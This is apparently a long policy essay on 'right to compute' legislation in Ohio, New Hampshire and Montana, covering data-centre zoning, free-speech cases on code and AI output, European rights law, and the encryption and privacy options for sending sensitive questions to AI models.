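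The committee then narrowed the grounds on which cities can restrict data centres. The original bill listed "preventing and remediating" public nuisances as a compelling interest, but the amended bill lists only "remediating" them. Zoning is mostly preventive, because a city decides where a noisy building may go before anyone builds it. Under the amended bill, a city that refused a site because it feared noise could no longer cite the listed interest. It could argue for an unlisted one, since the list is probably not exhaustive, but it would have less support in the text. The amendment partly met a request from Reason, which had asked the committee to narrow this exception and warned that hostile towns might use nuisance ordinances to extract money from data centres after they were built.

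Another change lets public bodies control how their employees use AI, so a city could forbid its staff from pasting residents' records into a chatbot.

The committee approved the amended bill in June 2026, and in July it was awaiting a vote by the full House. There is no sign that the House had voted by late November. If the bill does not pass before the legislature's term ends at the end of the year, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

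### Families, start-ups and data centres

Barkley and Chinault defend these bills using the examples of a family's home server and a start-up's software. Opponents think the bills would mainly benefit companies with data centres. The wording covers all three. ALEC's definition of computational resources includes "infrastructure", and the act's exception for nuisances from data centres would be unnecessary if the act didn't protect data centres.

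The Buckeye Institute's *HB392 Will Position Ohio as National Leader in AI* recommends the Ohio bill partly because it would encourage investment in data centres. In *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act*, Hedger (2026), writing on behalf of NetChoice, a trade association of internet businesses, urged legislators to pass the bill.

Governments are now restricting data centres, while the family that needs official approval for its server remains hypothetical. Henry (2026), in *Lame duck data center legislation?*, reports that Ohio had more than 100 active moratoriums on data centres in September. In November, Ohio voters approved all 21 local ballot questions that restricted or blocked them, according to WVXU's *Data center action one question facing Ohio lawmakers during lame duck* (2026). HB 392 would forbid cities to "enforce, or maintain" an unjustified restriction as well as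 to pass a new one, so it would apply to bans that voters have already approved. For at least the next few years, developers would have far more occasion to use the right than families would.

The Ohio Mayors Alliance's *Data Centers, Local Control, and What's Next at the Statehouse* (2026) says HB 392 would make cities defend routine zoning conditions under a very high standard and expose them to costly lawsuits. This is a fair reading, but cities could argue that the bill violates home rule, the power of self-government that Ohio's constitution gives them. Ohio courts have struck down state laws that did nothing except limit what cities may legislate, and HB 392 looks vulnerable on the same ground.

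Rutschilling (2026), in *Interested Party Testimony*, objected on behalf of an Ohio environmental group that the bill doesn't name protecting a local water supply as a compelling interest. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because a court would almost certainly accept drinking water as one. A city that set the same limit on withdrawals for every large industrial user could also argue that it was regulating water, not computing. A rule aimed only at data centres would be harder to defend, because the city would have to show that it was narrow, which could take years in court.

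Demetriou, one of HB 392's two sponsors, also wants limits on developers and introduced a bill to end public subsidies for new data centres and keep them off prime farmland (Ohio House of Representatives, *State Representatives Demetriou, Workman Introduce Legislation Addressing Public Costs and Community Impacts*, 2026). The two bills are compatible because HB 392 does not bind the legislature. Together they would move control over data centres from the cities to the state.

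### The turn towards moratoria

The right to compute reached these legislatures just as many of their members were turning against data centres. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) found that about 11% of the bills on data centres in the 2026 sessions created or increased incentives, down from about 32% in his earlier survey.

New Hampshire's Republicans changed course within months. By September, Governor Kelly Ayotte was calling for a moratorium, and the Senate president soon said her chamber would pursue one. The Concord Monitor's *In policy shift, Republicans say they'll pursue a moratorium* cites a poll in which 67% of residents opposed building data centres locally. That summer, New York had become the first state to adopt a one-year ban, according to the New Hampshire Bulletin's *Lawmakers say push from public, governor behind new batch*.

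HB 1124 would not have prevented New Hampshire's legislature from passing a moratorium in 2027, since a later statute normally overrides an earlier one. It would have affected a town that wanted to act before the legislature did, and that town would have been in much the same position as Missoula.

### Could a statute separate a home from a server farm?

A law could restrict large data centres without restricting home computers, and electrical load is the simplest way to separate them. One of the moratoriums that New Hampshire legislators are drafting for 2027 would cover only data centres that use 20 megawatts or more at their peak. A home computer with a powerful graphics card might draw one kilowatt, a twenty-thousandth of that, so even a much lower cut-off would exempt it. Voters can also draw the line by type of facility. The twelve Ohio city charter amendments described in WVXU's *Ohio's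 midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026) ban only hyperscale sites, the very large ones that mostly serve big technology companies. HB 1265 set no minimum size and covered any facility with "a large group of networked computer servers", which might have included a university's.

But a developer could divide one large project into several buildings just below the limit, so the statute would have to count together everything under common control on neighbouring land. A right that stopped at 20 megawatts also might not protect people who rent their computing. A start-up with forty graphics cards in someone else's 100-megawatt data centre uses very little power, but the data centre is over the limit.

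It would be better to separate rules about computing from rules about buildings. The act could protect what people own, run, train and encrypt on any hardware, rented or not, while exempting ordinary rules on land use, noise, water and electricity. A city could then refuse a data centre on a particular site, but it could not tell the start-up which models to run inside an existing one. The act could keep the strict test for equipment below, say, ten kilowatts in a home or small office, so that a hostile city could not use zoning against home servers. Montana's mining law is a partial precedent because it has a separate rule for private residences.

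The Mackinac Center says states can deal with data-centre zoning separately from the right to compute. An exemption for building rules would do that and address most of the mayors' complaint. It would also make the bills less attractive to supporters who want them to bring in data centres, which may be why none of the texts from Montana, ALEC, New Hampshire or Ohio includes such an exemption.

### Federal pre-emption

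The federal government can pursue part of the same aim by displacing state rules. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Department of Justice to set up a body to review "onerous" state AI laws, and states that keep such laws could face lawsuits or lose federal broadband money, according to WLRN's *House starts to advance rules on massive data centers* (2026). The order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would need to win in court or persuade Congress to act. Pre-emption by Congress would bind state legislatures, which a state right-to-compute statute mostly cannot do. But it would not give anyone a right to compute, and Congress could replace a state's licensing rule with a stricter federal one. Politicians may also treat AI models and data centres differently. In Florida, House leaders held back the governor's AI bill of rights because they wanted federal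 rules to come first, while a House committee voted 24 to 1 for new restrictions on data centres. In Congress, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, introduced a resolution with the opposite aim to right-to-compute laws. Engadget's *Ro Khanna calls for the right to oppose data centers* describes it as an outline for a law that would protect communities' power to reject data centres.

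## Whether existing constitutional rights already protect computing

A statutory right to compute would add little if the US Constitution already protected computing as strongly. Parts of the Constitution plainly apply to computing. The First Amendment protects speech, including much of what people write and draw with computers. The Fifth requires the government to pay when it takes someone's property, and the Fourth generally requires police to get a warrant before they search a hard disk. On the view that these protections are enough, the historian already has the rights she needs, and listing protected tools in a statute would only provoke arguments about the ones left out.

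Supporters of the new statutes partly agree. Writing for the James Madison Institute, Taylor Barkley claims that the right to compute "doesn't create a new right; it affirms an existing one". He compares it with free speech, which the First Amendment protected long before anyone imagined the internet. He still wants legislatures to state the right, because waiting until everyone understands the technology could mean years or decades of uncertainty.

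Barkley understates what the statutes do, though the worry about delay is reasonable. The federal Constitution protects property only weakly against ordinary regulation, so a ban on selling powerful graphics cards would probably be upheld if a court treated the cards simply as property. The warrant rule limits police searches of computers but doesn't help someone whom the state forbids to buy one. Montana's compelling-interest test gives much stronger protection than either. The American tradition of owning tools without permission, which Barkley and Chinault invoke, may show only that legislatures seldom interfered.

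That leaves speech, which is the best hope for anyone who thinks the Constitution already does the job.

### Three cases about code

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and in source code, the human-readable text of a program. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed an export licence to publish even the paper. He sued in 1995.

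In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with Bernstein by two judges to one. The majority reasoned that encryption source code is expression because cryptographers use it to state ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. The Commerce Department, which by then ran the export licensing scheme, could refuse a licence whenever it thought publication inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. It could also refer an application to the President, who had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The majority held that the scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a rule that stops speech before publication.

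The judges stressed that their ruling was narrow. They wrote that much software surely isn't expressive, and they left open how strictly a court should review a better-designed rule. They also suggested that controls on encryption might infringe the privacy of everyone who relies on it, which is the closest any of these cases comes to a general right to use a computing tool.

The opinion no longer binds any court. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, leaving Bernstein with no appeals ruling in his favour. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the case ended in 2003, after eight years, when the trial judge, who had repeatedly ruled for Bernstein, found that he lacked standing to challenge the new rules.

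Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code without a licence, but would need one for the electronic version if it contained controlled software. The trial judge thought the code was too functional to count as speech. The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that what the code can do matters when a court weighs the government's reasons under intermediate scrutiny. It sent the case back because the rules had changed, without deciding whether the government could require the licence.

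The third case applied that approach. Film studios encrypted DVDs so that only licensed players could play them, and a program called DeCSS removed the encryption. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, posted DeCSS on its website. The studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans trafficking in tools that bypass such protections. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that computer code can be speech but upheld an order forbidding Corley to post DeCSS or knowingly link to it.

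A program can act at the click of a mouse, without a person having to read it and decide to follow it, as a cook does with a recipe. The court therefore distinguished the information DeCSS conveyed to people from what it made computers do, and found that the DMCA targeted only the latter. The court compared the law to a ban on skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would be valid even if some of the keys had slogans on them.

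This is why a court can call code speech and still let the government restrict it fairly easily. The First Amendment applies, but the level of scrutiny depends largely on the government's reason for acting. If Congress banned programs that display criticism of the president, it would be restricting a message, and strict scrutiny would apply. A ban on programs that break digital locks is content-neutral, so courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which doesn't require the government to choose the least restrictive method. In Corley's case, the judges also gave great weight to how quickly copies of DeCSS could spread around the world.

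Function and explanation are harder to separate in practice than the skeleton key analogy suggests, because a law against a tool can easily frighten people who want to explain how it works. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* gives the example of Edward Felten, a professor who had decrypted software protecting digital music and faced a threat of liability if he presented his findings.

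Junger and Corley remain good law in their own circuits, and later courts cite them together, but not every software rule raises a free speech question under them. A software company cited Junger, the Sixth Circuit's decision, to challenge an Arizona law that required it to open its car-dealer systems to others. The trial court found that Junger did not support the challenge.

### Publishing, running and training a model

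All three cases concerned programs that people could read, but nobody can learn much by reading a model's weights in order. The Bernstein majority relied heavily on the difference between source code, which is meant for people to read, and the machine code a computer executes. By that standard, weights are closer to machine code. But researchers do analyse weights to find out how models work, and publish them so that others can check the results. A court would probably find weights expressive enough for the First Amendment to apply.

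The outcome would then depend on the kind of restriction. If people needed an official's permission to publish weights, and the official could refuse on vague grounds or never answer, the scheme would share the defects the Bernstein majority found in the export rules. A ban on publishing any model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen would be easier to defend. The government could cite Corley in support, because the ban would be about what the weights do and nobody can recall them once they are public. But DeCSS had essentially one function, while a language model has thousands of lawful uses, so banning a model would burden far more speech. The government would also have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural", a phrase the Sixth Circuit took from the Supreme Court.

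Even if code is expressive, running it may not be, as Villasenor's essay in Scientific American points out. In his example, the software in a driverless car may express its programmers' ideas, but steering the car expresses nothing. He contrasts this with Refik Anadol's *Unsupervised*, an AI-generated artwork at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, where the computation produces the art. It seems to follow that protection for running a model, if there is any, depends on what the person uses it for. A historian who runs a model to write a book has a good claim to protection, while someone who runs the same model to control a greenhouse has almost none.

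The Second Circuit made a similar distinction in an earlier case, Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli. The defendants sold a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, and instructed them to obey it "with no second-guessing". The court held that the government could make the sellers register, because customers were meant to follow the signals mechanically. The same words might well have been speech for customers who treated them as advice. The claim that the signals are speech would be even weaker for an AI agent that trades directly from its owner's account, since no person reads them.

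Rules that apply to everyone seldom raise a speech problem, even when they affect people who are speaking. The Ninth Circuit gave the example of building permits, which a newspaper needs for a printing plant just as any other business would. A limit on how much power household appliances may draw would be similar, but a limit on language models alone would be more vulnerable. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell almost entirely on a few large newspapers.

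The cap on model size that Villasenor discusses is the hard case for training. Its defenders would say that it regulates computation and affects artists only incidentally. They could compare it to a noise ordinance, which may limit the volume of outdoor concerts as long as it doesn't single out one genre. Opponents would reply that generative AI exists largely to make prose, pictures and music, so the cap's effect on expression is far from incidental.

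Defenders of compute caps seem to have the better argument about training, while opponents seem to have the better one about use. When a developer trains a model, nobody has yet received anything from it, and a cap that counts operations applies regardless of what the model is learning. Even a court that accepted the opponents' argument would probably apply only intermediate scrutiny, unless the cap depended on content. A rule against training models on writings hostile to the government, for example, would target ideas and should face strict scrutiny whatever the model's size.

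### Whether AI output is speech

The person who receives a model's output may have the strongest claim, because the First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The recipients won on their own right to receive the material, so the Court did not have to decide what rights the foreign senders had. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) relies on this kind of reasoning. In it, Corbin Barthold fears that a government with power over chatbots' answers could use it to rewrite history and slant accounts of current events.

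In *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024), Peter Salib argues that several scholars misread existing law when they concluded that it protects AI outputs. Lawrence Lessig had thought that courts applying the usual doctrine would probably protect them, and treated this as a reason to rethink the doctrine. Salib is concerned about safety. If models could soon carry out cyberattacks or design pandemic viruses, legislatures would need laws to control model outputs, and full protection would put those laws in serious doubt.

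Both views can be partly right. A state that ordered chatbots to deny climate change would be controlling what listeners may hear, which is objectionable whether or not the chatbot is a speaker. A rule that stops a model from giving working instructions for a nerve agent has a purpose unrelated to anyone's opinions, but it still restricts information, so a court might have trouble classifying it.

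Garcia v. Character Technologies was the first prominent test. Megan Garcia's teenage son died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. Garcia sued the app's developer for wrongful death and product liability, among other claims. According to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), the defendants compared the chatbot to computer-controlled characters in video games and argued that the First Amendment barred the claims.

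On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. Legal Newsline quotes her as "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech", because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model qualify. She also doubted that the technology was like a book, a film or a game. *In lawsuit over teen’s death, judge rejects arguments* (Payne, 2025) reports that her refusal applied only to the current stage of the case and that she allowed the company to assert its users' First Amendment rights.

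Akin Gump's title therefore overstates the ruling. The judge declined to decide for the company at the outset, but she did not rule that output is never speech. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, had filed a brief arguing that output cannot be speech because it lacks human intent, and that nobody could settle the question before hearing evidence. Her order is much closer to the second argument. The part about users' rights may prove more important than the part that made headlines, because it leaves room for the claim that people are entitled to receive output.

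The free-speech group FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's analysis cursory. FIRE thinks earlier cases against other media should have barred the suit. A defendant has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case, and this one settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. Other judges are free to disagree with it.

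Defenders of constitutional protection often cite Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on selling violent video games to children. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports one commentator's warning that without protection a government could order chatbots to recognise only two genders. The warning is sound, but a court could forbid that order and still let a parent sue over a product that encouraged a child to harm himself, because the parent's claim does not depend on which political views the product expressed.

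Other chatbot cases have not settled the point so far. Two days before the Garcia ruling, a Georgia judge threw out a radio host's defamation suit over a false answer from ChatGPT. She relied partly on the high standard of fault that the First Amendment requires when a public figure sues for defamation. This gave OpenAI some of the protection a speaker gets, but she did not set out a general theory of AI speech. In 2026 a federal judge let a suit over a murder-suicide proceed, but OpenAI's motion in that suit was about a related case in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

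In April 2026, a California judge directly restricted a listener. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the judge told OpenAI to keep one man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May. His former girlfriend had alleged that he used ChatGPT to harass her and that she was in immediate danger. A temporary order against one man for that reason would have a fair chance of surviving almost any constitutional test, but a law barring everyone with a psychiatric history from using chatbots would be much harder to justify.

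### European and international law

European law gives computer users more grounds for a legal challenge, though those grounds are rarely decisive. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information, and the European Court of Human Rights has long applied it to equipment. In Autronic AG v. Switzerland (1990), the authorities had refused a Swiss electronics company permission to use a satellite dish to show a Soviet television programme at a trade fair. The court found a violation, reasoning that restricting the means of receiving information also restricts the right to receive it. Someone who uses a graphics card to run a language model could make much the same argument.

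The campaign site Right to Compute relies on freedom of thought instead, citing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the Convention and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. To get the absolute protection given to inner thought, a computer owner would have to persuade a court that a calculation on her computer is part of her thinking, and a court seems unlikely to agree.

Scientific freedom is a more promising basis for a right to train. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights requires states to respect the freedom indispensable for scientific research, which fits a researcher training a model better than freedom of expression does. The covenant also recognises a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. Shany (2025) calls this right "relatively obscure" in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, but thinks it could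 support demands for AI in services such as health care. It is one of the few possible bases in existing law for a positive right to AI. The United States signed the covenant but never ratified it.

Most of these rights can be restricted, and courts use a proportionality test to decide whether a restriction is allowed. The restriction must have a clear basis in law and pursue a legitimate aim. It must be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim, and necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work as well. Its benefit must also justify the burden on the people affected. The two European courts phrase the test differently and apply it more strictly in some fields than others.

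Suppose a country bans private possession of the weights of any model that can give detailed help with making a pathogen. An American judge would first decide which level of scrutiny applies, and that decision would settle much of the case. If the judge saw the ban as a rule about property, it would almost certainly survive. Under strict scrutiny, it might fail because the state could screen orders for synthetic DNA instead. A European judge would also consider DNA screening, but might accept the government's view that screening alone was not enough. The Strasbourg court in particular allows national authorities a "margin of appreciation", or some latitude in judging what their country needs.

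The final balancing step of the proportionality test can work in the owner's favour. Under strict scrutiny, judges mostly consider whether the aim is important enough and whether the rule fits it. A European judge could find that the ban was the only effective method and still strike it down, because it prevented very little harm and deprived a great many people of a useful tool. Two judges could easily disagree about that balance, and American lawyers who distrust proportionality often object to it for this reason.

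The larger difference is what an owner has to prove before the state must give a serious justification. If France confiscated the historian's graphics card, she could rely on the Convention's protection of possessions without having to show that computing is speech, and the state would have to show a fair balance between the public interest and her loss. An American in her position has much more reason to seek a new right, because without a speech claim, a court may apply only the rational-basis test.

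A stated right to compute would therefore change less in Europe. It would help most with training, which has the weakest link to expression, and it might somewhat strengthen the owner's side when courts weigh competing interests. European law usually allows proportionate limits on nearly every freedom of this kind, so the new right would not bring in anything like Montana's test unless its drafters departed from that pattern. European courts can also derive specific rights from general ones, as Germany's Federal Constitutional Court did in 2008 when it found a right to the confidentiality and integrity of computer systems in the country's 1949 constitution.

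Shany nevertheless doubts that judges should do all the adapting. He argues that treaties written for other purposes can be adapted only so far, and that general principles give states and companies too little guidance. His argument resembles Barkley's case for writing the right down, but his proposed bill of rights has a different list, covering access to AI, data protection, bias, transparency, manipulation, human decision-making and accountability. It would therefore support more regulation of AI companies as well as more access for individuals. He also reports that many human-rights specialists fear "rights inflation", and that human-rights law developed mainly to regulate states. For now he recommends informal standards that technology companies could adopt in their own policies, which would at least reach the firms that control most people's access to AI.

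## The right to encrypt, and private use of AI

A right to encrypt would not make chatbot conversations private, because the company that runs the chatbot normally has to decrypt users' messages to process them.

Messages between people work differently. When the historian writes to her sister on Signal, a messaging app, end-to-end encryption ensures that only their two phones can decrypt the text. Each phone creates a private key, which never leaves it, and a public key, which the other phone uses to compute a secret that the two share. The historian's phone scrambles the message with that secret, Signal's server passes on the scrambled version, and her sister's phone unscrambles it. If a court ordered Signal to produce the message, the company would have no readable copy to hand over. The encryption only protects the message between the phones, so it doesn't help if her sister forwards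 the message or a thief unlocks either phone.

A conversation with a hosted AI model is encrypted on its way to the company's server, but the server decrypts it before the model processes it. The model turns words into numbers and multiplies them by its weights, and doing this with encrypted text would ordinarily produce a meaningless answer.

Messaging apps with built-in AI blur this difference. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) looks at WhatsApp, where users could reach Meta's assistant through the search bar or by typing "@Meta AI" in a chat with other people. A question in the search bar involves none of the encrypted conversation. The paper's greater concern is the assistant inside a chat, where it looks like another contact. The other members may reasonably think everything in the chat stays between them, even after someone in the chat has sent some of it to Meta.

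### One question, four set-ups

Suppose one of the historian's interviewees told her in confidence that his brother set fire to the village mill in 1961. She wants a model to read the interview and identify which letters in the archive support his story. Her choices compare as follows.

| Set-up | Who can read the question | Who can tell that she asked it | What she has to trust | What it costs her |
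|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted service | The AI company, and anyone it or a court lets in | The AI company | The company's promises and security | Nothing, or a subscription |
| Anonymising proxy | Usually both the proxy and the AI company | The proxy, and anyone who can work it out from the text | The proxy's promise to keep no records | A fee for each question or a prepaid balance |
| Protected hardware enclave | Nobody outside the enclave, if it works | The service knows who she is but can't see the question | The chip makers, the enclave's software and the security of the building | A subscription, and usually a weaker model |
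| Her own machine | Anyone who can get into the machine | Nobody else, if the machine is offline | Her own device and software | The hardware, the electricity and a weaker model |

Outside contractors may be able to read questions sent to a hosted service. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* covers a proposed class action that alleges this about ChatGPT. In another privacy suit, OpenAI argued that the user had accepted terms saying it might disclose her prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). HRF advises dissidents not to type anything into such a service that they would mind seeing in a newspaper.

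A proxy would still pass along the details about the village, the mill and the two brothers, and anyone who knows the area could probably guess who was asking. The proxy also sees her internet address unless she disguises it. HRF recommends proxies that take bitcoin, so users don't need a credit card, but bitcoin payments go on a public ledger and investigators can often trace them. A proxy works much better for a question that is embarrassing only if linked to a name, such as one about a medical symptom.

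An enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose memory the processor keeps encrypted, so that even the owner of the server can't read it. Using such hardware to protect data while a program works on it is called confidential computing. Before the historian sends anything, her app has to check that it is talking to a real enclave running the right program, which it does by remote attestation:

1. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the software that the enclave has loaded.
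2. It signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. Her app verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program the service has published.
4. If they match, the app encrypts her question so that only that enclave can open it.

Large models run on graphics chips, so these need the same protection. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chip, the confidential-computing company Phala found that the protection slowed responses to typical questions by less than 7%. Phala has an interest in a low figure, but the result is plausible because the extra encryption mainly affects data moving in and out of the chip, which does most of its work at normal speed. Maple AI and Tinfoil, the services of this kind that HRF suggests, run open-weight models, so the historian couldn't use them to question a model whose developer keeps the weights secret.

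Attestation lets her check which program is running, but somebody still has to read that program to make sure it doesn't save her questions. The hardware's protection can also be broken. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems. With such a key, a dishonest operator can make an unprotected machine pass as an enclave. The attacker needs physical access to a server, which rules out most criminals but not the company that owns the building, or a government that can order the company to let it in.

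People who sell the technology sometimes claim more for it. Brittany Kaiser, head of the infrastructure company Alpha Compute, told a confidential-computing conference in June 2026 that users could "mathematically prove" that nobody was sharing their data without consent. The mathematics proves only that a signature is valid, and the rest of her claim depends on the chip. Converge Digest's *Brittany Kaiser Calls for Data Ownership and “Right to Compute”* (2026) reports that she used the same speech to launch a "Right to Compute" campaign against state restrictions on data centres, which her company builds.

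If a small model can handle the mill fire task, running it at home is the best choice. The next section covers the hardware this requires. But HRF warns that agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks, are not privacy tools. If she controlled her local model through Telegram, for example, Telegram might be able to see her instructions.

### Computing on text that stays encrypted

Homomorphic encryption would let a server answer the question without decrypting it. In a toy version, the historian wants a server to add 5 and 7 without learning either number. She adds a secret 83 to the first and a secret 41 to the second, then sends 88 and 48. The server returns their sum, 136. She subtracts her two secrets, which total 124, and gets 12.

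Fully homomorphic schemes allow multiplication as well as addition, which covers most of what a language model does. Programmers approximate the remaining steps with those two operations. Each operation adds a little noise to the encrypted numbers, and the server has to reduce the noise periodically with a slow procedure called bootstrapping, or it would make the answer unrecoverable.

This kind of encryption makes data much larger. With the settings in *Cachemir* (2026), a system for running language models on encrypted data, one encrypted block holds 32,768 numbers and can take up about 29 megabytes. The same numbers would take up about 65 kilobytes unencrypted, at two bytes each.

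*Cachemir* needs just under 100 seconds to produce one token with Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, on a single Nvidia A100. This figure is the sum of separate timings for the parts of the model. Without encryption, the same chip reads about 16 gigabytes of weights for each token, which takes about 8 thousandths of a second. Encryption therefore makes the model around ten thousand times slower. A 300-token answer, about the length of a long paragraph, would take roughly eight hours instead of a few seconds.

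Adding chips doesn't always speed up the computation. *TurboFHE* (2026) tested an earlier multi-chip system, *Cerium* (2025), on a workstation with consumer graphics cards and found that it ran slower on eight cards than on four because the links between the cards were too slow. *TurboFHE* looks for a better way to divide the work on each machine, which should help but can't make up for a ten-thousandfold slowdown by itself.

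If homomorphic encryption took much less computation, it would be the only one of these methods that let the historian use a secret commercial model without trusting the company or its hardware to keep her question private. The company would still know that she was a customer and how often she asked. For now, the method suits small calculations much better than conversation.

### Orders to weaken encryption

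The leading European judgment is Podchasov v. Russia, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in February 2024. Russia's security service had ordered Telegram to help it decrypt the messages of six terrorism suspects. Telegram said it couldn't do this without creating a weakness that affected everyone. The court accepted this and held that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate and violated the right to private life, because it risked forcing providers to weaken encryption for all users.

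Russia had left the Convention system by then, so the ruling did little for Telegram's users there. It matters more in countries that still belong, including the United Kingdom, whose courts must take the Strasbourg court's judgments into account.

In January 2025 the British Home Office served Apple with a technical capability notice, an order requiring it to be able to give the authorities access to customer data they are legally entitled to see. The order covered Apple users worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action*. In response, Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection, its optional end-to-end encryption for cloud backups, from British customers the next month. After American politicians objected, Britain dropped the order and issued another that applies only to users in Britain. Apple is challenging that one too, according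 to Singh's *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access*.

On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, ruled that the government could no longer refuse to confirm that the notice existed. The notice remains in force, and a final hearing is expected in 2027, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*. iMessage and FaceTime are still end-to-end encrypted in Britain.

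Podchasov gives Apple a good argument, since the company would have to keep a way into the backups of millions of people whom nobody suspects of anything. The government can reply that backups differ from live messages and that Apple already holds the keys to ordinary iCloud backups, so it would only have to stop offering the extra encryption. The reply has some technical merit, but it does less to answer the complaint about proportionality, because most of the people who would lose the extra encryption are innocent.

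These notices bind companies, so they wouldn't apply to the disk the historian encrypted herself. But a separate British law lets the police, usually with a judge's permission, order a person to hand over a key, and refusing can be punished by two years in prison, or five in some cases. The American rulings on publishing encryption code, Bernstein and Junger, don't settle whether a government may issue either kind of order, so a full right to encrypt would have to cover both explicitly.

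### The European Union's scanning proposal

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to scan for child sexual abuse material and for grooming of children. Mondaq's *Chat Control* explains that an order could last up to 24 months for abuse material and 12 for grooming, and that the proposal covered end-to-end encrypted services. Such a service can't scan messages on its server, so it would have to use client-side scanning, in which software on the phone inspects a message before encrypting it.

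Supporters can point to a serious problem. Reports of child sexual abuse online rose from one million in 2010 to more than 23 million in 2025, according to Punto Informatico's *Deepfake AI e streaming di abusi sui minori diventano reati*. The figures show how much the police would lose if companies stopped looking, but they don't measure how much abuse itself has grown, because part of the rise must come from better detection and from many reports of the same images.

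Parliament and the member states have both since rejected compulsory scanning of encrypted messages. A temporary rule that lets companies choose to scan messages lapsed in April 2026, and the EU revived it in July until April 2028. Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* reports that the revived rule excludes anything to which end-to-end encryption has been, is being or will be applied. The words "will be" matter most because they also exclude client-side scanning, which checks messages before they are encrypted.

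The dispute over a permanent law is now mostly about services that are not end-to-end encrypted. The member states want to let companies choose to scan all their users, while Parliament wants to make them scan only suspects (Meister, 2026, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*). Parliament also insists on a judge's approval and a search limited to known material (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). Talks at the end of September did not settle the point (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). In late November the Irish presidency of the Council, where the member states' governments meet, still hoped for a deal on 8 December.

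None of this would do much to keep the historian's question about the mill private. The temporary rule concerns communication between people, which excludes her exchange with a chatbot, so a victory for encrypted messaging would leave the AI company as free to read her prompts as before.

### Chat logs in court

Courts can usually make a company hand over conversations it can read. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers wanted the logs as evidence in their copyright cases. OpenAI no longer had to save new logs after that September, but it had to keep those it had already set aside. The order did not affect business customers whose contracts forbade OpenAI to store anything.

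The publishers then asked for 120 million logs, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. It later tried to hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. Wang refused to allow this, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026, as Lee (2026) describes in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*. Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests, but thought these were sufficiently protected by the small size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and an order restricting what the lawyers could do with the logs. He also noted that users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily, unlike people whose phones the police had tapped.

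The safeguards would probably protect someone who asked for a soup recipe, but they would do less for the historian. Software can remove her name and email address, but the story of the mill would still identify the brothers to anyone who knew the village. The interviewee never agreed to any terms of service, so the point about volunteering doesn't apply to him.

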